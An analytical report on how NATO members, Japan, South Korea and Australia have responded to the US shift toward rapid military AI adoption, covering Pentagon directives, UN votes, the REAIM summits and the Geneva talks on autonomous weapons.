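# How US allies have responded to Washington's speed-first policy on military AI

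## What Washington changed, and what allies had agreed with it before

Military AI ranges from software that sorts drone footage to munitions that find and strike targets by themselves. Much of the language for limiting these systems comes from the United States, especially from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which was issued in 2012 and last known to be revised in 2023. By the end of 2024, most US allies had accepted commitments similar to the American ones to test such systems thoroughly and keep the ability to switch them off.

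Since 2025 the US government has treated fielding military AI too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfect systems. The other members of NATO, along with Japan, South Korea and Australia, now have to choose whether to keep the older wording in their own policies, adopt the American emphasis on speed, or attempt both. Washington has also voted against or declined to sign international texts that most of these governments support. Whether an ally has moved away from the United States depends on where the two stood before and on what Washington has changed, which in some places is less than the tone of its recent documents suggests.

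### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the human role

The Pentagon calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the target, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has picked. The Pentagon also recognises operator-supervised weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own while a person watches and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives examples that show how hard these labels are to apply to real machines. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drone's category therefore depends partly on the rules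 of the force that flies it, and two allies could buy the same aircraft and use it under different rules.

A decision-support system is software that sorts data, proposes targets or suggests actions to a human, who decides, and it does not carry out attacks itself. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped write its current AI policy, gave Lee (2026) an example in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*. A model can analyze an image of 20 people, detect that none of them was there the day before, list the planes and artillery within range and recommend which to use. A person still gives the order, but the software has already done much of the selection.

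Directive 3000.09 governs weapons and expressly excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a military can deploy targeting software widely without the directive's special review. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing that gap by counting as a weapon system any software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Until governments accept a definition like that, a promise about autonomous weapons covers only part of what people usually worry about with AI and killing.

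"Human control" is the broad term for any requirement that people direct, supervise or can stop the use of force, and campaigners often ask for "meaningful" human control. US Directive 3000.09 instead requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has to approve each strike, because a commander can exercise that judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon that will then act alone. According to Just Security, US diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting.

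The rival phrase has no agreed definition either, and in many cases the two would lead to the same practice. For example, a navy could probably let a supervised defence system fire at incoming missiles under either phrase. They differ when a drone loses its radio link and keeps searching an area for something to attack. A commander's earlier decision may satisfy the American formula, but it would not satisfy a government that wants a person to be able to intervene until the end.

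### The common ground up to 2024

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is mostly about procedure. An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development starts and again before it reaches the troops. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the research chief at the first stage and the acquisition chief at the second. A weapon must go through the whole process again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Exempt weapons include all semi-autonomous ones, as well as supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at equipment such as incoming missiles or drones.

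The directive also sets engineering requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or go back to the operator for more input. Operators need clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and testers must try the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI also apply, including one that calls for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

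Allen told Lee that the US military has no policy against developing offensive autonomous weapons with AI, but that it does subject them to extra technical and procedural scrutiny. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the revision, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) that one aim was a shared understanding of the policy inside and outside the Pentagon.

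Washington took the same approach abroad with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in The Hague in February 2023. By late November 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Under the declaration's commitments, which resemble the Pentagon's own principles, governments should give military AI well-defined uses, test it across its whole life, and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is non-binding and has no mechanism for checking compliance. NATO members had already adopted their own six Principles of Responsible Use in 2021.

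The Pentagon tied its domestic rules to this diplomacy. A 2021 department memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, one of which called for cooperation with allies "to advance global norms grounded in shared values", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The commitments that allies shared with Washington before 2025 were about process. They had no common prohibition on any class of weapon and no common rule that a human must approve each attack. Several allies wanted more than that, and had disagreed with the United States about it before Washington adopted its speed-first policy.

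The two main US policy texts of 2026 do not mention the declaration, so its current standing in Washington is uncertain. An ally's own endorsement does not depend on US support.

### The memo of 9 January 2026

The plainest statement of the new policy is the AI strategy memo issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's leadership and all combatant commanders to turn the military into an "AI-first" force and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

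In AI research, "alignment" is the degree to which a system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word. His sentence comes in a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant little more than patience with rough early products. But he made no exception for weapons, and the memo covers everything from office assistants to what it calls "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. Read more broadly, his sentence is hard to reconcile with a directive whose stated purpose includes minimising failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

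The instructions that follow are more specific than the slogan:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- Seven flagship projects report every month on how fast they deploy. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from statute.
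- Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a review of their funding.

Hegseth also listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which he wanted "blockers" removed. Testing was the part of Washington's earlier agreement with allies that nobody disputed. The board's waiver power could matter even more, because the senior review of autonomous weapons rests on departmental policy and, on a plain reading, the board could waive it. However, Hegseth's memo does not name Directive 3000.09, and it is not publicly known whether the board has ever used its power this way.

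Hegseth redefined "responsible AI", under a heading about ending "utopian idealism", to mean models free of ideological tuning and of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. His demand for an end to those restrictions set off the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February. He also told the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The memo mentions allies once, as a source of access, capabilities, investment and insights for shared objectives. Hegseth neither asked them to change their own rules nor offered them a role in setting American ones.

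### The presidential memorandum and the order to update the directive

President Trump extended the policy to the whole national security apparatus on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. The first, adoption, includes an instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, his predecessor's policy on the same subject, and its associated guidance. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), a commentary in Small Wars Journal, presents the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

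NSPM-11 is milder than Hegseth's memo. Trump ordered agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he kept testing and verification as duties, whereas Hegseth had treated them partly as obstacles. Trump defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An ally could easily accept that definition. It does not specify who monitors the system or whether the correction comes before or after a weapon fires.

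The accountability pillar keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the privacy of Americans. It does not address responsibility for strikes. Trump also instructed the Secretary of State to draw up a strategy for engaging allies on threats from foreign AI, and to share intelligence findings where appropriate. The instruction did not cover common standards for military use.

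The most important passage for the allies is section 3(a), in which Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and be consistent with the four pillars. Trump did not say whether the phrase about human judgment should stay.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December no revised text had appeared publicly, and the January 2023 version was still the latest available outside the US government. An unpublished revision may exist, since the Pentagon had rewritten its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. But claims that a new directive is in force, or that it has removed the human-judgment requirement, need a supporting document, because an order to update a policy is not evidence of what the update contains.

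Some American politicians saw early that the revision would affect allies. Senator Gallego's office published questions asking Hegseth to say by 26 June whether the department had studied how adversaries might cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American basing and overflight rights. Host governments grant those rights, and their voters would be watching if such an accident happened.

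### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The third big step was organisational. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth told troops at Quantico, Virginia, that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them to all the services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He wants the command to have "service-like authorities", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, and to bring operators and entrepreneurs together so that decisions and money move closer to frontline units.

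The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November that sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending the president a proposed commander and 1 October 2027 as the target for an initial capability (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent reports that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. But according to a lawyers' summary in National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can set one up under existing law and notify Congress, though the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Under the November memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already holds if Congress does not act.

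National Law Review reports that the Army's guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. The new command's announced mission concerns scale, cost and adaptation. It would bring more weapons that can attack by themselves up for review and strengthen the institution that wants them approved, but it does not change the rules on when they may attack.

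### Which wording is gone and which remains

Trump cancelled National Security Memorandum 25 and its accompanying guidance by name, which makes them the clearest deletion. No comparable act has removed the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither Hegseth's memo nor NSPM-11 includes it. Hegseth's memo uses the word "human" once, in a quotation about "human flourishing" from an executive order. NSPM-11 mentions "appropriate human oversight" once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. Leaving the phrase out is a sign of priorities, but it does not repeal a directive. On the public record, the human-judgment wording, the two rounds of senior approval and the 2020 ethical principles all remain in place.

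In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ, most had taken at least first steps to follow the 2021 tenets on responsible AI. Four of the ten officials told the auditors that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the division that teaches the tenets had also filled only three of its ten authorized posts, and the Pentagon expected to fill no more.

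Officials have given spoken assurances that go further than the written policy. In early April 2026 Trump told *Time* magazine that he would not let AI make lethal decisions. "It's a decision that a president has to make," he said, as quoted by Lee. That wording fits a decision to start a war better than a decision to carry out a single drone strike. Hegseth was less forthcoming before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April, where he spoke of the need to stay ahead and of how AI helps with targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told him that she had not yet heard him say he would not allow AI to make final targeting decisions, and Lee's account of the hearing contains no such promise from him.

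In June, an unnamed Pentagon official gave a firmer assurance, telling Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Directive 3000.09 is less strict. An ally that wants reassurance can therefore rely on the directive, which requires less but is still in force, or on a stronger statement that the next official may not repeat.

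The April targeting doctrine, the subject of the same report, is in tension with this promise. Its new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for the effects of their attacks. The passage on autonomy is a forecast and authorises no weapon, but it is the strongest sign so far that American planners expect to move towards autonomous systems. It concerns the whole targeting process, much of which is outside the scope of Directive 3000.09.

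Congress may settle the formula before the Pentagon does. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the 2023 review process into law. The draft also spells out what the phrase requires, including supervision by human operators, a means of stopping the weapon and records of how it selected its targets. The committee also endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to make the most of them. The House version leaves far more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress. Much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds.

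## Signing and voting on military AI without the United States

The United States began voting against general UN texts on military AI in November 2025, two months before Hegseth's memo. Nearly all its allies carried on without it. No other NATO member opposed the resolution that Washington rejected, nor did Japan, South Korea or Australia. Support was less complete at a summit in Spain three months later, where seven NATO members besides the United States are missing from the list of governments that endorsed the final text.

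### A declaration in Paris

The earliest allied text of this period came before the American votes. The AI Action Summit in Paris closed on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, with two documents. HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, a note from a Dutch think tank, lists them as a general Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence and a Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems. Sixty states signed the general statement, including China and India but not the United States. That figure does not measure support for the weapons declaration.

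The title of the weapons declaration contains the phrase "human control", where Directive 3000.09 uses "human judgment" instead. This wording fits the older disagreement between Washington and some of its allies. It is unlikely to have been a response to the speed-first policy, which Hegseth first put in writing eleven months later.

The declaration also had little visible effect on later diplomacy. The UN Secretary-General mentioned it in his June 2025 report on military AI (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in a footnote). But when governments met in Spain a year after Paris and listed the relevant developments since 2024, they left it out.

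### A UN resolution from two allies

Two US allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, wrote the resolution that the United States later opposed. They first introduced it in 2024 in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. It covered military AI generally, because the Assembly handles autonomous weapons in a separate resolution. The United States voted for the 2024 text, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them.

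In the 2025 version, the Assembly went further and decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, where governments could discuss the Secretary-General's report and what to do next. The meetings would be open to all members, companies, academics and campaigners. The Assembly also urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and this one set no limit on any weapon or practice.

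This time the United States voted no. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives the First Committee's vote on 6 November as 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists 163 votes in favour and also 5 against. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting no, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

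So every other NATO member, Japan, South Korea and Australia either voted yes or did not vote. Sixteen of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The list of sponsors shows that most of these allies supported the text. Bruun and colleagues count 66 co-sponsors besides the two countries that wrote the text. They name the main sponsors, including the Netherlands, 28 other NATO members, South Korea and Australia. They do not name Hungary, Montenegro or Japan, which may still have been among the other co-sponsors.

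Allies could also show sympathy for the American position without opposing the whole resolution. Governments that vote for a resolution but dislike part of it often record their reservations in an explanation of vote. Reaching Critical Will lists seven governments that explained their votes on this resolution: Belarus, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Russia and the United States. The list includes no other NATO member, nor does it include Japan, South Korea or Australia.

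States also voted on individual paragraphs, after the United States, Israel, Iran and Russia asked for votes. In the First Committee, no paragraph drew more than four votes against, and all of those could have come from the five states that opposed the whole text. As many as twelve states abstained on a single paragraph, so a few allies may have had doubts about details.

### The American objection

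American diplomats said in the United States' *Explanation of vote* that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". They said the resolution risked leading to central control over the technology and over American troops. They called the attempt to settle the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty" that would stifle innovation.

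This was strong language for a text that set up a three-day discussion, but the fear behind it had some basis. The Secretary-General had recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, and the Geneva meeting was a smaller version of that. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* treats the meeting as probable preparation for an open-ended working group, a formal UN body that any member state can join. Allies that voted yes were at least willing to keep that possibility open.

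The diplomats' objection was about who should make the rules, not about anything the resolution contained on the human role in using force. They cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles for AI as proof that the United States was the "gold standard" for military use of AI. They added that Washington welcomed engagement with other nations on the subject "outside the UN".

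An opportunity came within three months at a non-UN summit whose earlier rounds the United States had helped to lead.

### What governments endorsed in A Coruña

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, bring governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in 2023 and South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, less than four weeks after Hegseth's memo. Each summit produced a non-binding text that governments could endorse. The endorsement totals for the first two come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by two researchers in Singapore, and the third comes from the endorser list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

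| Summit | Text | Endorsing governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The REAIM document that governments endorsed at A Coruña says decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", but it does not use the phrase "human control". It says the nature and degree of human involvement should be "appropriate", given factors such as the operational context, the system's function, and its users' training and fatigue.

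That is close to the American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Pentagon lawyers could have accepted it. It goes further than Directive 3000.09 in one respect, by covering targeting software. But it does not require that a person approve each strike or be able to call one off. The endorsers also affirmed that states and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility.

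The clearest change from the Seoul text is that the A Coruña text omits the passage on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear use. According to Just Security, that passage was the main reason China refused to endorse the Seoul text. China had accepted the Hague text a year earlier, which suggests that the Hague text had no such passage. RSIS attributes the omission at A Coruña to nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on their arsenals. That explains why governments ignored a proposal for a binding nuclear agreement from the process's expert advisory commission, but it explains less well why they dropped a non-binding line that the United States had endorsed in 2024. The organisers may have hoped to win China back, but China did not endorse the A Coruña text either.

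The A Coruña text kept the warnings about escalation, in cautious wording. Its endorsers named "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" among the risks of military AI. To reduce the danger of unintended escalation, they proposed that states share information about their policies, hold joint exercises and consider crisis-communication arrangements. The proposals on crisis communication are specific enough for two defence ministries to act on, though all of these measures are voluntary and "as appropriate". Just Security reports that one of the three parts of the Seoul text dealt with AI's impact on international peace and security. The A Coruña text has no separate part on that subject, and most of it is about how each country should organise its own work.

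The A Coruña endorsers differ most from Washington on testing, which Hegseth's memo treated partly as an obstacle. They recommended writing testing and evaluation requirements into doctrine and procurement, with certification "where appropriate". They also recommended considering risk assessments before deployment and keeping audit trails that include incident reports. They warned that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking it, citing artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. The text describes benefits of military AI, such as better-informed decisions and protection of civilians, but never describes slow adoption as a danger. On paper, these governments kept the commitments they had shared with the United States before 2025 and did not take up the adoption-first framing.

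However, a government could endorse the text without changing anything at home. The practical part opens with "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable", followed by 21 numbered items. Some repeat duties that states already have, such as complying with international law and reviewing the legality of new weapons where a treaty requires it. Others go further and use firm language, such as "maintain audit trails", but they are still invitations. A few are only invitations to "consider" or "encourage" a step. The text sets no deadlines or reporting duties, and nobody checks compliance.

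The text that governments endorsed includes only two of the expert commission's five core recommendations, according to RSIS. Governments left out the nuclear agreement, a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts.

### Who signed

Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 85 countries attended the summit and 35 had endorsed the text when the summit closed on 5 February. By 26 February the number was 40, and Spain's Foreign Ministry later listed 45. Governments often need time to approve a text at home, so the closing-day figure in most newspapers made support look weaker than it was. Even 45 is well short of the total in Seoul.

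Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members are on the Spanish list, as are Japan, South Korea and Australia. The table below compares that list with the sponsors Bruun and colleagues name for the UN resolution.

| Government | Named sponsor of the 2025 UN resolution | Endorsed the A Coruña text |
|---|---|---|
| Albania, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Türkiye, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
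| Australia, South Korea | Yes | Yes |
| Hungary, Japan | No | Yes |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia | Yes | No |
| Montenegro | No | No |
| United States | No (voted against) | No |

The six governments in the fourth row are the most informative cases. They had put their names to a UN text on the same subject only months before A Coruña, and none switched sides in the December vote, when American opposition was already public. Their absence from the Spanish list is therefore poor evidence that they reject international work on military AI or that they follow Washington whenever it objects.

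Something else must have changed by February, possibly relations between the United States and Europe. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the two, and uncertainty about where the relationship was heading, had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. The timing fits, since RSIS points to alarm over a possible American annexation of Greenland in the weeks before the summit, after the UN vote. But Waldersee names neither the delegates nor the countries they had in mind, and does not report that American officials asked anyone to stay out. Strained relations also did not affect every government the same way, since Denmark, which had the most to lose in the Greenland dispute, endorsed the text.

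Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, gave Waldersee a different reason, saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Her explanation also fits the six. By sponsoring the UN resolution they had agreed to a meeting, whereas the A Coruña text contained recommendations on procurement, testing and rules of engagement. Poland had made a similar distinction at the UN, where it sponsored the general resolution but abstained the same day on the one about autonomous weapons. But Türkiye did the same at the UN and then endorsed the A Coruña text.

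The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to accept them. He said Russia and China were moving fast, which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. His government signed, which shows that an ally can feel pressure to move quickly from rivals rather than from Washington and still keep its older commitments.

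Losing the United States as an organiser probably mattered too. According to Just Security, it had been involved in the first two summits but did not plan to drive discussion at the third. It had also run a parallel project, the Political Declaration, with a plenary meeting and working groups, but that process stopped when the administration changed in 2025. No other government has as many diplomats available to collect signatures. The third summit was also delayed from 2025 to 2026, and RSIS thinks it lost momentum as a result. RSIS is less convinced that the new UN discussions drew support away from the summits, since the Netherlands and South Korea are behind both.

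Transatlantic tension can explain only part of the fall in endorsements. The total dropped by at least 16 between Seoul and the later Spanish list. Even if all seven missing allies had endorsed the Seoul text, they and the United States would account for at most half of that drop. The rest came from countries outside NATO, for which a quarrel between Washington and Europe is a less obvious reason to hold back. Afina's explanation and the lack of an American organiser apply to those countries just as well.

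The summit also tested the American explanation from the previous autumn. If the UN had been the only problem, Washington should have found it easier to accept a voluntary text agreed outside it, particularly one worded so much like the Pentagon's own. An American official could reply that the endorsers noted the UN resolutions in the opening paragraphs, and that the same two countries sponsor both efforts. Just Security sees a broader cause, citing an American defence strategy that dismisses the "rules-based international order" as an abstraction. That reading fits the record better, because the United States stayed out of both forums even though the demands on it were still small.

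### Back at the UN in 2026

The exchange that the Assembly had ordered took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) calls it the first gathering under UN auspices on military AI and its implications for peace and security, and reports that the United States was among the countries that did not attend. The allies who wanted the discussion held it without the country that builds much of the technology they use. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) counts the discussions as a new forum for international norms on military AI. American diplomats had said they wanted to prevent roughly this development, and by staying away they gave up the chance to shape it as participants.

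In the autumn, the Netherlands and South Korea brought another resolution on military AI to the UN, where it passed for the third year running, according to the South Korean government's news site in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The United States showed no sign of softening its position. In October it was one of five countries to vote against the separate resolution on autonomous weapons, which 163 supported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

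## Talks on rules for autonomous weapons

US allies disagreed about a treaty on autonomous weapons before Washington adopted its speed-first policy, and they still do. Belgium wants binding rules quickly. The United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea reportedly prefer a voluntary text, as the United States does. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to spend two more years writing a document without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

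### How the Geneva talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that its parties extend by adding protocols. It has five protocols, each covering one type of weapon, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The parties added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so his detailed reports from Geneva come from one side of the argument.

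A protocol binds only the states that join it. In May 2026, for example, the laser ban had 111 parties while the convention itself had 128, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. An ally could therefore let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and never ratify it, though it would have to explain that to its voters.

The parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* points out. A delegation that stays silent counts as agreeing. Because one objection is enough, a government that dislikes a proposal can leave it to another country to object.

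Governments first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Any party can take part, and the members speak for their governments. The group works by consensus and can only make recommendations to the parties, so governments could block a treaty either in the group or when the parties consider its recommendations.

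In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to draw up "elements" of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance what legal form it would take. The chair, Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, based the work on a draft he kept revising, known as the rolling text. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the text's three subjects in 2024 were what counts as an autonomous weapon, how the laws of war apply, and what governments should do to comply with them.

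### Two tiers and the joint draft articles

Many governments and campaigners favour a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Regulation could limit the types of target a weapon may attack, the area it may search or the time it may stay active. Supporters can still disagree completely about which weapons belong in each tier.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Campaigners would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. A narrower proposal would ban only what international humanitarian law already forbids. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

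Suppose an army sends a drone to spend 20 minutes searching an empty stretch of desert for tanks. Both versions would probably allow that, with conditions. If the drone were hunting individual soldiers, the Red Cross's version would ban it. The narrower version would allow it if the drone could reliably tell soldiers from civilians and its commander met the other legal requirements.

In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly submitted draft articles to the expert group. The articles were based on existing law and included both prohibitions and regulatory measures. For instance, they would have prohibited weapons designed to attack civilians, which were already illegal. The articles did not commit anyone to a treaty, but they showed that Washington and six close allies could agree on the content of rules while leaving the legal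 form open.

By November 2026 the United States was arguing its case in its own paper. The joint articles are not among the proposals for a new mandate that 日本時事新聞 compares. The seven may still have agreed with one another, because they had come together over content and governments were by then arguing mostly about legal form and deadlines. Their public positions had diverged on UN resolutions about these weapons, which Washington had begun voting against. Poland abstained on the 2025 resolution in committee, and no other member of the group is known to have voted no with the United States.

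The approach in the joint articles outlasted the group's visible cooperation. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its elements by consensus, so both Washington and its allies accepted them. As 日本時事新聞 summarises the text, governments should:

- keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control
- limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, its duration and its area
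- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable a weapon
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

The experts also affirmed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Their definition excludes any weapon for which a person chooses the specific target and the time of the attack, so the rules do not cover much of what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. The Red Cross complained that the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law and failed to agree on the content of any new prohibition.

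The chair's March draft was broader. It required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The phrase combined the American term, "judgment", with the rival term, "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States then insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version does not mention ethics, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

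Human Rights Watch does not say which government deleted which words. Some of the deletions would be odd for Washington to want, because reliability and traceability are among the Pentagon's own ethical principles, and NATO has similar principles. Allies who agreed to the September text gave up wording in these talks that they had already accepted at home, perhaps because any one of them would have blocked the whole report by insisting on it.

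### Three years of votes at the General Assembly

Austria has led a second effort at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly cannot add a protocol to the CCW, but its votes can show how much support one would have. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) gives the vote totals for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) give the 2025 totals, and *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the 2026 figures.

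| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

In 2024 the Assembly ordered two days of informal consultations in New York. Ninety-six states attended in May 2025 and could discuss ethics, human rights and armed groups, which the Geneva talks had largely left aside. The 2025 resolution was more modest. Its sponsors asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" and did not schedule another meeting in New York. The resolution required almost nothing of the United States, which still voted against it.

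No visible group of allies followed the United States into opposition. In the year that Washington switched from supporting the resolution to opposing it, abstentions in the First Committee fell from 13 to 8. Votes in favour also fell by five, but more countries missed the vote. In 2026 support was back above its 2024 level, even though the resolution now called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

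Five governments voted no in 2026: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. No other NATO member opposed the text, nor did Japan, South Korea or Australia. China was one of the nine governments that abstained, so at most eight allies did. In 2025 Türkiye and Poland abstained in committee, and a few other allies may have abstained or missed the vote, but allied governments did not vote as a bloc.

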